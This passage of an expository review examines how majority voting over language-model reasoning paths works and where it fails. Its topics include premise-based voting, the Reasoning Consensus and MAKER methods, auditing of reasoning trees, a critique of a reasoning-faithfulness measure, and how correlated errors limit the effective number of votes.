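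The written premises also may not have produced the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer but was not mentioned in its stated reasoning. In other experiments, models often gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. If a model settles on an answer first and writes the reasons afterward, those reasons can still be checked for truth and consistency, but agreement among them in a vote is weaker evidence than agreement among steps the model actually used.

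### When decompositions have no common list of premises

All the comparisons above require every voter to judge the same premises. Paths that follow one decomposition nearly meet this condition because they share the same sub-questions. Different decompositions have different sub-questions, so there may be no common list of premises to vote on.

In the bakery problem, one path relies on the premises that the bakery baked 96 rolls and sold 72 in the morning. Another relies on the premise that three trays were left at midday. Each premise gets one vote for and none against, because it appears in only one path. Its absence from the other path can't count as a vote against it, so there is no disagreement for a vote on premises to resolve.

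Voting is still possible if the lists overlap. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, consider a committee that will hire a candidate only if two papers are both excellent. Professor 1 has time to read only the first paper and judges it excellent. Professors 2 and 3 read both, more hastily, and judge the first not excellent and the second excellent. If someone who judges one paper is right with probability $q$ and someone who judges both is right about each with the smaller probability $p$, the most accurate rule weights their votes by

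$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} \quad\text{and}\quad \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p$ at 70%, the two hasty readers have a combined weight of 1.69. If $q$ is 80%, the careful reader's weight is 1.39, so the committee rejects the candidate. If $q$ is 90%, the careful reader's weight is 2.20, and the candidate gets the job. A similar rule could combine trees that each answer only some of the sub-questions, if someone knows how accurate they are. But it still requires each voter to judge part of one shared list. It can't combine a premise about rolls with one about trays until someone has worked out how the two are related.

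Even with a shared list, the result can depend on how finely the question is split. Bovens and Rabinowicz show this with a conclusion of the form "(A or B) and (C or D)". Suppose a job requires a degree or five years' experience, and also French or German. In one path, the applicant has a degree and speaks French. In another, the applicant has the experience and speaks German, and in a third, the applicant has none of the four.

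| Level of the vote | Result | Qualified? |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate facts | Each loses 2 to 1 | No |
| "Degree or experience" and "French or German" | Each wins 2 to 1 | Yes |
| Final answer | Yes wins 2 to 1 | Yes |

The judgments are the same in every row. With decomposition trees, the choice of level depends partly on where the model happened to stop splitting. A premise-based vote, unlike a conclusion-based one, can therefore change its result even when no path's judgments have changed.

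Without a common list, one can still check whether the premises behind an answer are *compatible*, meaning they could all be true at once, or *contradictory*, meaning they could not. The two bakery paths have compatible premises, because three trays of eight rolls are 24 rolls, which is also what remains when 72 of 96 are gone.

A vote on final answers can also hide premises that contradict each other. Suppose the question is whether a woman named Ada was old enough to vote in 1950, when the voting age was 21. In one tree, the sub-question is when she was born, and the answer, 1925, would make her about 25. In another, the sub-questions are when she left school and at what age, and the answers, 1945 and 17, would make her about 22. Both trees lead to a yes, and they share no sub-questions, so comparing their sub-answers would reveal no disagreement. But someone born in 1925 was not 17 in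 1945, so at least one tree has a false premise.

Ada was old enough on either account, so the contradiction doesn't make the answer wrong. But at least one tree has a false premise, so their agreement is weaker support than two sound derivations would be. The contradiction stays hidden only because of the question asked. If the election had been in 1948, Ada would have been about 23 according to the first tree and about 20 according to the second, and their answers would have differed.

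To find such conflicts, someone has to work out consequences that neither tree states, in this case the year of birth implied by the school record. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee et al., 2026) takes a step toward a common list by merging equivalent steps from different paths, on the view that shared steps are stronger evidence than a shared answer alone. Merging can show that two paths state the same premise, but the premises about Ada's birth and schooling are not equivalent, and they conflict only when combined.

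Comparing trees in pairs can also miss a contradiction. One tree might contain the premise that a town's bridge is older than its church, another that the church is older than the mill, and a third that the mill is older than the bridge. Any two of these premises can be true together, but all three cannot.

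## Can the vote be taken on the reasoning steps instead?

Reasoning paths that split a question in different ways don't share a list of steps to vote on. Parulekar and colleagues construct one by merging equivalent steps from finished paths. The alternative is to fix the steps in advance, so that each vote is between attempts at the same step. Fixing the steps has worked far better, though on a task that is unusually easy to divide.

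### From twelve paths to one graph

Reasoning Consensus, a method from Parulekar and colleagues, starts with twelve reasoning paths, three from each of four open models with at most about 14 billion parameters. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, turns each path into a graph. It splits the text into single claims, labels each one as a plan, a fact from the question, an inference or the conclusion, and records which earlier claims each claim depends on.

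The program then looks for claims that several paths share. It converts each claim into a vector, groups claims with similar vectors, and has Qwen3.8-27B check every group. The check separates claims that only look alike, such as the same calculation with different numbers. Without it, accuracy in one run fell from 69.9% to 67.5%. Having the model compare claims in pairs took 1,247 calls per question instead of about 17 and was no more accurate.

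Each merged step $c$ gets a weight

$$W(c) = \frac{n_c}{12}\,\max_{P}\left(\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} W(p)\right)$$

where $n_c$ is the number of paths that contain the step. Different paths may derive the same step from different premises, and $P$ stands for one such set of premises. The strength of a set is the average weight of its members, and only the strongest set counts. A fact taken from the question has no premises, so its weight is just $n_c/12$.

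In the paper's example, 8 of 12 paths contain a particular step. Some derive it from premises with a strength of 0.5 and others from premises with a strength of 0.3. The step's weight is the share of paths that contain it times the higher strength, which is 8/12 × 0.5, or 0.33. The calculation runs from the facts up to the final answers, and the answer with the highest weight wins.

Averaging the premises' weights is questionable. Suppose an inference needs three premises, and 12 paths contain the first, 12 contain the second and 1 contains the third. Averaging gives a strength of (1 + 1 + 0.083)/3, or 0.69, although the inference fails if the third premise is false. If the weights were probabilities that the premises are true, and the premises were independent, one would multiply the weights and get 0.083.

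Counting only the strongest set of premises can also penalize an answer for being reached in more than one way. Suppose twelve paths start from the same undisputed facts and split evenly between answers X and Y. All six paths to X go through one intermediate step, which gets a weight of 6/12, so X gets 6/12 × 0.5 = 0.25. The paths to Y take two routes, three paths each, so each intermediate step gets 3/12 and Y gets 6/12 × 0.25 = 0.125. Y therefore loses, although Lee and colleagues found that votes spread over several approaches were more accurate than the same number of votes from one.

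### What the weights change

Parulekar and colleagues compared their method, Reasoning Consensus, with a majority vote over the same twelve paths. They used 1,619 questions from seven benchmarks in law, science, medicine, logic and story interpretation, and ran everything three times. Reasoning Consensus scored 69.4% and the majority vote 69.0%. Two methods in which the models read and revise each other's answers scored 69.5% and 70.3%.

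Over the 4,857 results, the step weights corrected 110 of the vote's errors and introduced 91 new ones. If corrections and new errors were equally likely, a gap at least this large would occur about 20% of the time. Sorting the results by the majority answer's lead over the runner-up shows where the two methods differ.

| Lead of the majority answer | Share of results | Majority vote right | Reasoning Consensus right |
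|---|---|---|---|
| None (a tie) | 5.3% | 40.9% | 49.4% |
| Under 25 points | 13.6% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| 25 to 50 points | 16.9% | 55.0% | 54.5% |
| 50 points or more, not unanimous | 40.2% | 74.3% | 74.2% |
| Unanimous | 24.0% | 87.4% | 87.4% |

On ties, the method gained about 22 correct answers over a random choice, slightly more than its net gain of 19 overall, so in practice it is a tie-breaker. This is because an answer's weight in the formula includes its share of the votes. An answer with four votes can beat one with eight only if its reasoning is weighted more than twice as heavily.

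The method did best on law, science and medicine, where it was right and the majority vote wrong 58 times, and the reverse happened 33 times. Correct paths in these subjects tend to use the same facts and rules. On story questions, where correct paths often differ, it did no better than the vote. In a logic test that allows "uncertain" as an answer, 9 of its 13 new errors were on questions where "uncertain" was correct. There are many ways to argue that something doesn't follow, so the steps behind that answer may merge less often.

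The method uses 4.1 times as many tokens as the majority vote, about half of them for extracting the graphs. With the same number of tokens, the majority vote could use roughly 49 paths instead of twelve. In one run, its accuracy rose from 67.4% with four paths to 68.9% with twelve, so a larger vote might well have matched the method's 0.4-point gain, but the study didn't test this. The extraction also needs a capable model. When an 8-billion-parameter model extracted the graphs, Reasoning Consensus scored 68.3%, below the majority vote's 68.9%.

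The better argument for the method is that people can inspect its result. In one example, the question is whether Alice is related to Bob in the way a tax statute describes, as "a son or daughter of a brother or sister of the taxpayer". Eight of the twelve paths took Alice as the taxpayer, identified Bob as her uncle, and answered no. The other four found that Alice is the daughter of Bob's brother and correctly answered yes. The vote and the step weights both gave the wrong answer, but the graph lets a reader find the one step where the two groups diverge, which a vote count doesn't show.

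Eighteen graduate students tried this out on six questions each, two with the graphs, two with all twelve paths and a vote count, and two with the transcript of a debate between models. They had to identify the main point behind the majority answer and the place where the paths diverged. They were right 82% of the time with either the graphs or the vote count, and 79% with the debate. The median time per question was 3.4 minutes with the graphs, 5.1 with the vote count and 4.4 with the debate, and 14 of the 18 students preferred the graphs for future use. Because the students had to find the disagreement but not decide which paths were right, the experiment supports the claim that people can follow the reasoning faster with the graphs, but not that they catch more errors.

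The extracted steps are also paraphrases. When the students compared them with the original text, they judged 64% fully supported, 32% partly supported and 3% not supported at all.

### Is a widely shared step a sound one?

The weights are based on the idea that a step is more trustworthy if many paths contain it. This holds for slips. In one tax question where the vote was tied, only two paths contained the miscalculation that led to the wrong answer, so that step had little weight and the correct answer won.

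A high count doesn't show that a step is correct, because most paths can make the same mistake. In a medical question, six paths contained a step that called a birth defect an omphalocele, while the correct conclusion named gastroschisis, a different defect of the abdominal wall. A reader who trusted the count would have accepted the wrong diagnosis. Parulekar and colleagues call support "corroboration, not verification". Counts also tend to be high for steps that only repeat the question. In the tied tax question, both answers started from the same three facts, each of which appeared in ten to twelve of the paths, so those counts didn't help decide between the answers.

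A direct test would have experts mark individual steps as right or wrong and compare the marks with the counts. The study's closest test used a judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, to compare the best-supported reasoning for an answer with other reasoning for the same answer. After a correction for length, the judge chose the best-supported version 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The advantage is modest, and it depends on another model's assessment of which reasoning is sound.

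*Don't Overthink It* (2026) reports results for a method that samples an AI agent's next action several times and measures how often the samples agree. On the MiniHouse benchmark, steps with at least 75% agreement belonged to successful tasks significantly more often than steps with less than 50%. But easy tasks produce both agreement and success, so this doesn't show that agreement identifies the correct action within a task.

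One remedy is to have a model recheck the shared steps. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) describes a system that gives a model each step the paths agreed on and tells it to recalculate every number, using its own result where the two differ. This can catch a miscalculation that many paths share, provided the model doesn't repeat it. At the last step, the prompt also includes the majority answer, which may bias the model toward it.

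### Fixing the steps in advance

No merging is necessary if every voter works on the same step from the start. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this most clearly, using the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one error in a thousand moves has practically no chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake.

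Their system, MAKER, asks for one move per model call. The prompt contains the current position, the previous move and a complete two-rule strategy. If the previous move wasn't of the smallest disk, the model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The model returns its move and the resulting position, and the system samples repeatedly until one response leads every other by $k$ votes. The position from the winning response then goes into the next prompt.

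If each vote is correct with probability $p$ and all errors go to a single rival, the correct response wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

This follows from pairing each possible sequence of votes with the sequence in which every vote is flipped. If the correct response wins by $j+k$ votes to $j$, the sequence has probability $p^{j+k}(1-p)^j$. The flipped sequence, in which the wrong response wins, has probability $p^j(1-p)^{j+k}$. The ratio between the two is $p^k$ to $(1-p)^k$ for every $j$, so the overall odds that the correct response wins are also $p^k$ to $(1-p)^k$.

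Raising this probability to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of completing the puzzle without a single error.

| Required lead | Each vote 99% accurate | Each vote 99.9% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 | practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.9% |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, and the system made every move correctly.

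The timing of the votes matters as much as their number. Reasoning Consensus counts votes only after each path is complete, so an early mistake has already affected everything after it. MAKER votes on each step before starting the next, so a mistake that loses the vote doesn't affect later steps. This is a premise-based vote in which every voter accepts the earlier results. Voting on whole solutions would be useless for MAKER's tasks because hardly any of the solutions would be correct.

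The Towers of Hanoi suit this procedure in several ways. The strategy is in the prompt, so the model only has to carry it out. Each move depends on the current position and the previous move, not on the reasoning that led there. Each step has exactly one correct response, which a program can match character by character. The model is also right far more than half the time on every kind of move. Meyerson and colleagues could check this accuracy beforehand because the correct moves are known. In two separate runs on 10,000 random steps, GPT-4.1 mini never failed twice on the same step.

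Even so, some steps were much harder than others for no obvious reason. Step 10,241 took 18 votes. The program writes each peg as a list of disks from bottom to top, but in the wrong responses that the paper prints, the model mistook the first disk in one list for the top one, so it moved disk 13 onto disk 14, although disk 2 was on top. Two of these responses proposed the same wrong move but wrote down different resulting positions, so their votes counted for different answers. If the vote had been on the move alone, they would have counted together, and the vote would have been closer.

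To reduce such shared errors, MAKER discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format. Accuracy fell to about 90% once responses passed roughly 700 tokens, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. An earlier version of the program repaired faulty formats instead of rejecting them, which can allow a confused response to count as a vote. With these repairs and a generous length limit, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent.

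*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes MAKER as an example of the general principle that dividing a long task and checking each part can keep errors near zero. It also notes that its theory covers deterministic checks, not repeated sampling, so MAKER resembles the theory only in structure.

Most tasks are less suited to voting on each step. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) studies a fixed five-step decomposition for working out value-added tax. The system classifies the transaction, then determines the jurisdiction, the rate, any exemption, and whether the buyer must account for the tax instead of the seller. A wrong classification can distort all four later steps. If the model usually gets the classification wrong, voting on each step doesn't help, because every later vote starts from the wrong classification.

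MAKER also avoids the problem of choosing a decomposition, because its designers supplied one. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the model choose. For each multiplication problem, the model proposed several ways to split the task in two, and other calls to the same model voted on which to use. Further votes decided how to combine the parts. As the number of votes increased, accuracy reached 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit numbers. These results are encouraging, but multiplication can be split in standard ways and its answers are easy to compare. The system also keeps one decomposition and discards the others, so the experiment doesn't show whether different decompositions would have agreed.

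### Comparing paths where they diverge

When nobody can fix the steps in advance, it may be enough to examine the steps on which the paths disagree. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AgentAuditor that does this. It splits each path into steps and, starting from the first, merges similar steps into a tree that forks where the paths diverge. At each fork, a model called the auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses a branch. The auditor continues until it reaches an answer.

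In one example, the problem is how many pizzas to order for six friends, when a cheese pizza has twelve slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight. One path added the cheese and pepperoni slices together before converting them to pizzas, which can't work because the two kinds have different numbers of slices. Another counted Kate as a seventh eater, although the problem gave amounts only for the friends. Each mistake is easy to miss in a fluent solution, but comparing the solution with a branch that avoids the mistake makes it easier to notice.

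With three agents per question, AgentAuditor averaged about 3.2 points higher than a majority vote across four benchmarks and four ways of organizing the agents. The gains were smaller for stronger models. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, where the vote was already right on 92% to 94% of the problems, the gains were 0.4 to 0.7 points.

The researchers also trained the auditor on forks with one correct and one incorrect branch, so that it would not simply follow the larger group. They used two sets of factual questions to test the effect of this training separately from that of the tree.

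| Method | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three | 29.8% | 59.9% |
| Judge model reading whole paths | 30.5% | 58.5% |
| Auditor without training | 32.3% | 60.9% |
| Auditor with training | 34.2% | 63.4% |

The untrained auditor beat the judge by about two points on both sets, so comparing short stretches of reasoning seems to help on its own. Training the auditor added about two more points.

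The auditor also makes mistakes. Going by the published rates for MuSiQue, it overruled the majority on about 730 of 2,417 questions. Roughly 190 of these changes replaced a wrong answer with the correct one, and about 80 did the reverse. The rest, well over half, replaced one wrong answer with another.

An audit also can't recover a correct answer that none of the three paths reached. That was true of 83.1% of the questions the vote got wrong on MuSiQue and 76.2% on TriviaQA. The trained auditor corrected 64.8% of the remaining errors on MuSiQue and 47.7% on TriviaQA, or about 11% of all voting errors on each dataset. When all three paths gave the same answer, the system kept it, even if it was wrong.

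The tree works better for resampled paths than for different decompositions. In the bakery problem, one path starts by counting rolls and another by counting trays, so the tree forks at the root and the auditor must choose between two correct approaches that both end in 14. The auditor can avoid discarding a good branch by keeping several open and comparing their answers at the end. But because the paths share no steps before the fork, the tree loses its main benefit, which is to give the auditor a precise point of disagreement to examine.

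### Does voting make the reasoning more faithful?

All these methods treat the written steps as the basis for the answer. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. If faithful paths agreed more often than unfaithful ones, a majority vote would select for them. Deep Mehta of Adobe set out to test this in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, using four models on 100 GSM8K problems.

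Mehta sampled 1, 5 and 20 paths per problem and, in a separate prompt, asked each model for the final number without any reasoning. Mehta counted a path as faithful if its answer differed from this direct answer, because the reasoning had apparently changed the result. The table gives accuracy and the share of faithful paths.

| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 paths | Faithful paths with 1, 5 and 20 |
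|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 54%, 51%, 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 27%, 89%, 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 26%, 21%, 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 44%, 48%, 54% |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model. GPT-5.2 became more accurate with little change in faithfulness, while Claude became much more faithful and perhaps slightly less accurate. Mehta suggests that Claude was "overthinking", meaning that having to produce several paths made it doubt answers that were right at first.

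That explanation can't be right for this experiment. Each path comes from a separate call with the same prompt, so the number of paths drawn doesn't affect any one of them. The score is an average over all paths, not only those that voted for the winner. Drawing more paths should therefore make the average more precise without shifting it, and the averages for GPT-5.2 and Gemini did stay roughly the same. A jump from 27% to 89% and back to 66% is far too large to be chance and points to a measurement error.

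The program that extracts the answers may be at fault. If it picks the wrong number from a path, that number will probably differ from the direct answer, and the path counts as faithful. A single-path accuracy of 78% also seems too low for models released years after others had passed 90% on the same benchmark. A score of 74.3% isn't possible on 100 problems, so some results must be missing. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a similar fault in a test that removes steps from a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes. That test's extraction program had searched Claude's responses for category names and often matched a passing mention. After the correction, Claude's accuracy on a news classification task rose from 27% to 86%, and the share of steps that seemed necessary fell from 73% to 3.5%.

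Even with perfect extraction, the score would be hard to interpret. It counts a path as faithful if the reasoning turns a correct direct answer into a wrong one. One of Mehta's problems asks what a babysitter earns for 50 minutes at $12 an hour. The correct answer is $10, but three of five paths ended in $12. If the direct answer was $10, the score would count those three paths as faithful and the two correct ones as unfaithful. For an accurate model, the score mainly measures how often the model needs written steps. DeepSeek was right on 98% of the problems, so when its direct answer differed from the path's, the direct answer was nearly always wrong.

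The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether voting favors faithful reasoning. A better test would compare the paths that reached the winning answer with all the paths for the same question. It would also need a measure that doesn't treat every changed answer as a sign of faithful reasoning.

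## How much is another vote worth when errors are shared?

Paths sampled from the same prompt are independent on any one question, as the jury theorem requires, but not across a set of questions, because they tend to fail on the same ones. *Error correlation* measures how much more often voters are wrong on the same questions than independent voters would be. It is 0 if one voter being wrong on a question makes another no more or less likely to be wrong there, and 1 if all voters are always right or wrong together, in which case a second vote adds nothing. For values in between, a formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones.

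### The effective number of votes

Suppose $N$ voters are each right on a share $p$ of the questions, and every pair of them has the same correlation $\rho$. Write $X_i$ for vote $i$, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Each vote has variance $p(1-p)$, and each pair has covariance $\rho\,p(1-p)$. There are $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances, so the share of correct votes has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} X_i\right) = \frac{N\,p(1-p) + N(N-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p)}{N^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

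Independent votes would have variance $p(1-p)/N$. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent votes that would have the same variance as the correlated ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

With 40 votes and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of votes is 40/12.7, or about 3.1. As $N$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$, so at this correlation any number of votes is worth at most about 3.3 independent ones. The first ten votes provide 2.7 effective votes, and the fortieth adds less than 0.01. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that even a correlation of 0.1 limits a thousand voters to about ten effective votes.

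The correlation can be much higher than that. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between three calls to language models for trading signals, which makes the three calls worth 1.03 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, while three independent votes of the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

### Why uneven difficulty makes errors coincide

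Much of the theory of shared errors comes from software engineering. In *N-version programming*, which dates from the 1970s, separate teams write the same program and a computer takes the majority output, in the hope that the teams make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that the programs can fail on the same inputs even if the teams have no contact and no habits in common.

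They illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half of the time overall, so independence predicts two tails in 25% of tosses. The actual figure is

$$0.5 \times 0.4^2 + 0.5 \times 0.6^2 = 0.26$$

Neither coin affects the other. They land tails together slightly more often because both face the same condition.

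Questions of uneven difficulty do the same to votes. If $\pi_q$ is the chance that a sampled path is right on question $q$, then two paths are both right on that question with probability $\pi_q^2$. Averaging over the questions and subtracting $p^2$ leaves the variance of $\pi_q$, so the correlation between two paths is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\pi_q)}{p(1-p)}$$

The correlation is zero only if every question is equally hard. In the test described earlier, where the model is right 70% of the time on half of the questions and 40% on the rest, it is 0.0225/0.2475, or about 0.09.

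Shared errors have a large effect when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the others causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. A vote of five programs fails about a hundred times less often than a single program, but if failures were independent, it would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen programs, rather than the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

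### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number describes how much the share of correct votes varies, but that variation doesn't determine how often the majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) makes this point with voters who sometimes all copy one vote and otherwise decide independently. The next table compares that pattern with two kinds of uneven difficulty. In all three cases, a single vote is right 70% of the time and the correlation between votes is 0.2, so the effective number can't exceed five.

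| Source of the correlation | 11 votes | 101 votes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters copy one vote on a random fifth of the questions | 88% | 94% | 94% |
| Accuracy is 98% on 35% of the questions and 55% on the rest | 76% | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy is 84% on 68% of the questions and 40% on the rest | 76% | 69% | 68% |

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a normal approximation to turn the effective number into an accuracy:

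$$\Pr(\text{majority right}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{p-\tfrac12}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N_{\text{eff}}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For 101 votes it gives 83% in every row, far from all three actual figures. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) attributes the general result to Kaniovski, who showed in 2010 that groups with the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies.

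The last column follows from the fact that, with unlimited votes on a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong exactly when whatever the voters share has pushed their accuracy below one half. *Odds Law* states this as a theorem, and Eckhardt and Lee had earlier derived the equivalent result for programs. In the second row, accuracy never falls below 55%, so correlation only slows the improvement from adding votes. In the third row, accuracy falls to 40% on nearly a third of the questions, and more votes make the majority more likely to be wrong on those questions. Eckhardt and Lee also gave an example in which seven programs failed less often than any larger or smaller number. Much later, Chen and colleagues found the same rise and fall in accuracy with language models.

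The effective number of votes is useful for showing that votes repeat one another, but it doesn't show how often most of them are wrong.

### Separately written programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 trial cases, the programs ran on a million random inputs.

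The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect two or more to fail on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

The shared faults came from misunderstandings that a competent person could easily have. Several programs checked whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them. More than one programmer remembered that the angle could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. Because the rest of their code differed, one program with this fault failed 231 times and another 37 times, but the first failed whenever the second did. Different code around a shared mistake therefore gave little protection. The same could be true of decompositions that divide a question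 differently but rely on the same mistaken premise.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the trial cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

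Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a vote of three. Part of the drop is due to one program that failed 10,469 times, more than all the others together. Any two good programs can outvote it. Without that program, single programs would have averaged 173 failures.

The remaining failures seem to come from one group of programs that fail together. The average of 131 is almost exactly what would result if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A vote of three programs would then fail on those inputs if it included at least two of the 18, as 31% of the possible combinations do. With five programs the figure would be about 27%, so adding two votes would help little. But 27 of the programs never failed, and they would form a majority in a vote of all 48, so that vote would have made no mistakes.

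Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems and discarded the programs that failed basic tests. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for a vote of five, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%.

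Mixing prompts hardly helped, even though one of the three prompts asked for unconventional solutions. Votes that mixed prompts achieved 44% of the possible gain, compared with 42% for votes that used a single prompt. Failures coincided more on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allowed. The comparison with independence assumes that a program is equally likely to fail on every test, so some of the shortfall comes from hard tests rather than a specific shared mistake.

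### The error that remains after unlimited votes

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a model in which shared influences vary continuously, instead of dividing questions into a few types. Each voter $i$ has a hidden score

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $W$ is the same for all voters on a question and $\varepsilon_i$ belongs to one voter. All of these are independent standard normal variables. A voter is right if the score is at most $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, a cutoff that makes each voter right with probability $p$.

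In a very large vote, the individual parts cancel out. Half of the $\varepsilon_i$ are below zero, so most voters are right if $\sqrt{\rho}\,W$ is below the cutoff and wrong if it is above. An infinite majority is therefore wrong with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

For $p = 0.8$, the cutoff is 0.84. With $\rho = 0.6$, dividing the cutoff by $\sqrt{\rho}$ gives 1.09, which a standard normal variable exceeds about 14% of the time. Unlimited votes therefore reduce the error rate only from 20% to about 14%.

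| Error rate of one voter | Infinite vote, $\rho$ = 0.24 | Infinite vote, $\rho$ = 0.6 | Infinite vote, $\rho$ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 37% | 39% |
| 20% | 4% | 14% | 18% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 5% | 8% |

More accurate voters lose a larger fraction of their errors, because it takes a stronger shared influence to push them below one half.

This $\rho$ is a *latent* correlation, between hidden scores, whereas the earlier formula for the effective number of votes needs the correlation between the right-or-wrong votes themselves. The latent value is usually higher. For voters who are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to about 0.37 between the votes, which caps the effective number at 2.7. Putting 0.6 into the formula would wrongly give a cap of 1.7.

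### How correlated are language models?

Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks. The models had to approve or reject solutions to mathematics problems, short programs, answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and claims accompanied by evidence. Half of the mathematics solutions and 44% of the programs contained a planted error. Each model judged every item once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7, answering in one word without written reasoning.

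The median latent correlation between repeated samples from one model was 1.00, and the mean was 0.84. A vote of three such samples did practically no better than one sample. The average correlation between open models from different families was about 0.6. Being from the same family made no clear difference to the correlation after adjustment for accuracy and task. These estimates are rough because the method fails for models that approve or reject nearly everything, and about three quarters of the estimated correlation tables needed a mathematical correction before use.

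Larger committees helped somewhat. When Li and Hai increased the committee from 3 randomly chosen models to 25, the combined penalty for wrong approvals and wrong rejections fell by 21% on factual claims and by 11% to 13% on programs and misconceptions. It rose by about 3% on mathematics, where many of the smaller models were close to guessing, so extra votes added little information.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between votes directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes. Five of the models are already worth 1.96, and adding more similar models to the nine could not raise the total above about 2.6.

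The two studies' results are closer than they first appear. Kohli's models were right about 68% of the time on average, and at that accuracy a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.40 between votes.

Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8%. Weighting the models by their accuracy, which requires knowing some of the correct answers, raised the panel's score only to 72.2%. On a second set of sentences, the best model scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%.

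To separate difficulty from other causes of shared mistakes, Kohli also simulated models that voted independently within each of three difficulty levels, set by how much the 100 people disagreed. The simulation predicted about 94% accuracy for the panel. Allowing for difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with ten levels. Kohli concludes that the models share mistakes for other reasons. But a sentence can be easy for people and hard for models, and the variance formula above counts anything that lowers the models' accuracy on a question as difficulty. Where people disagree, the models may also share a reasonable reading that differs from the majority's. The experiment therefore shows that human disagreement poorly predicts where models fail together, but it doesn't show that difficulty for models plays a small part.

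### Requiring more or fewer approvals

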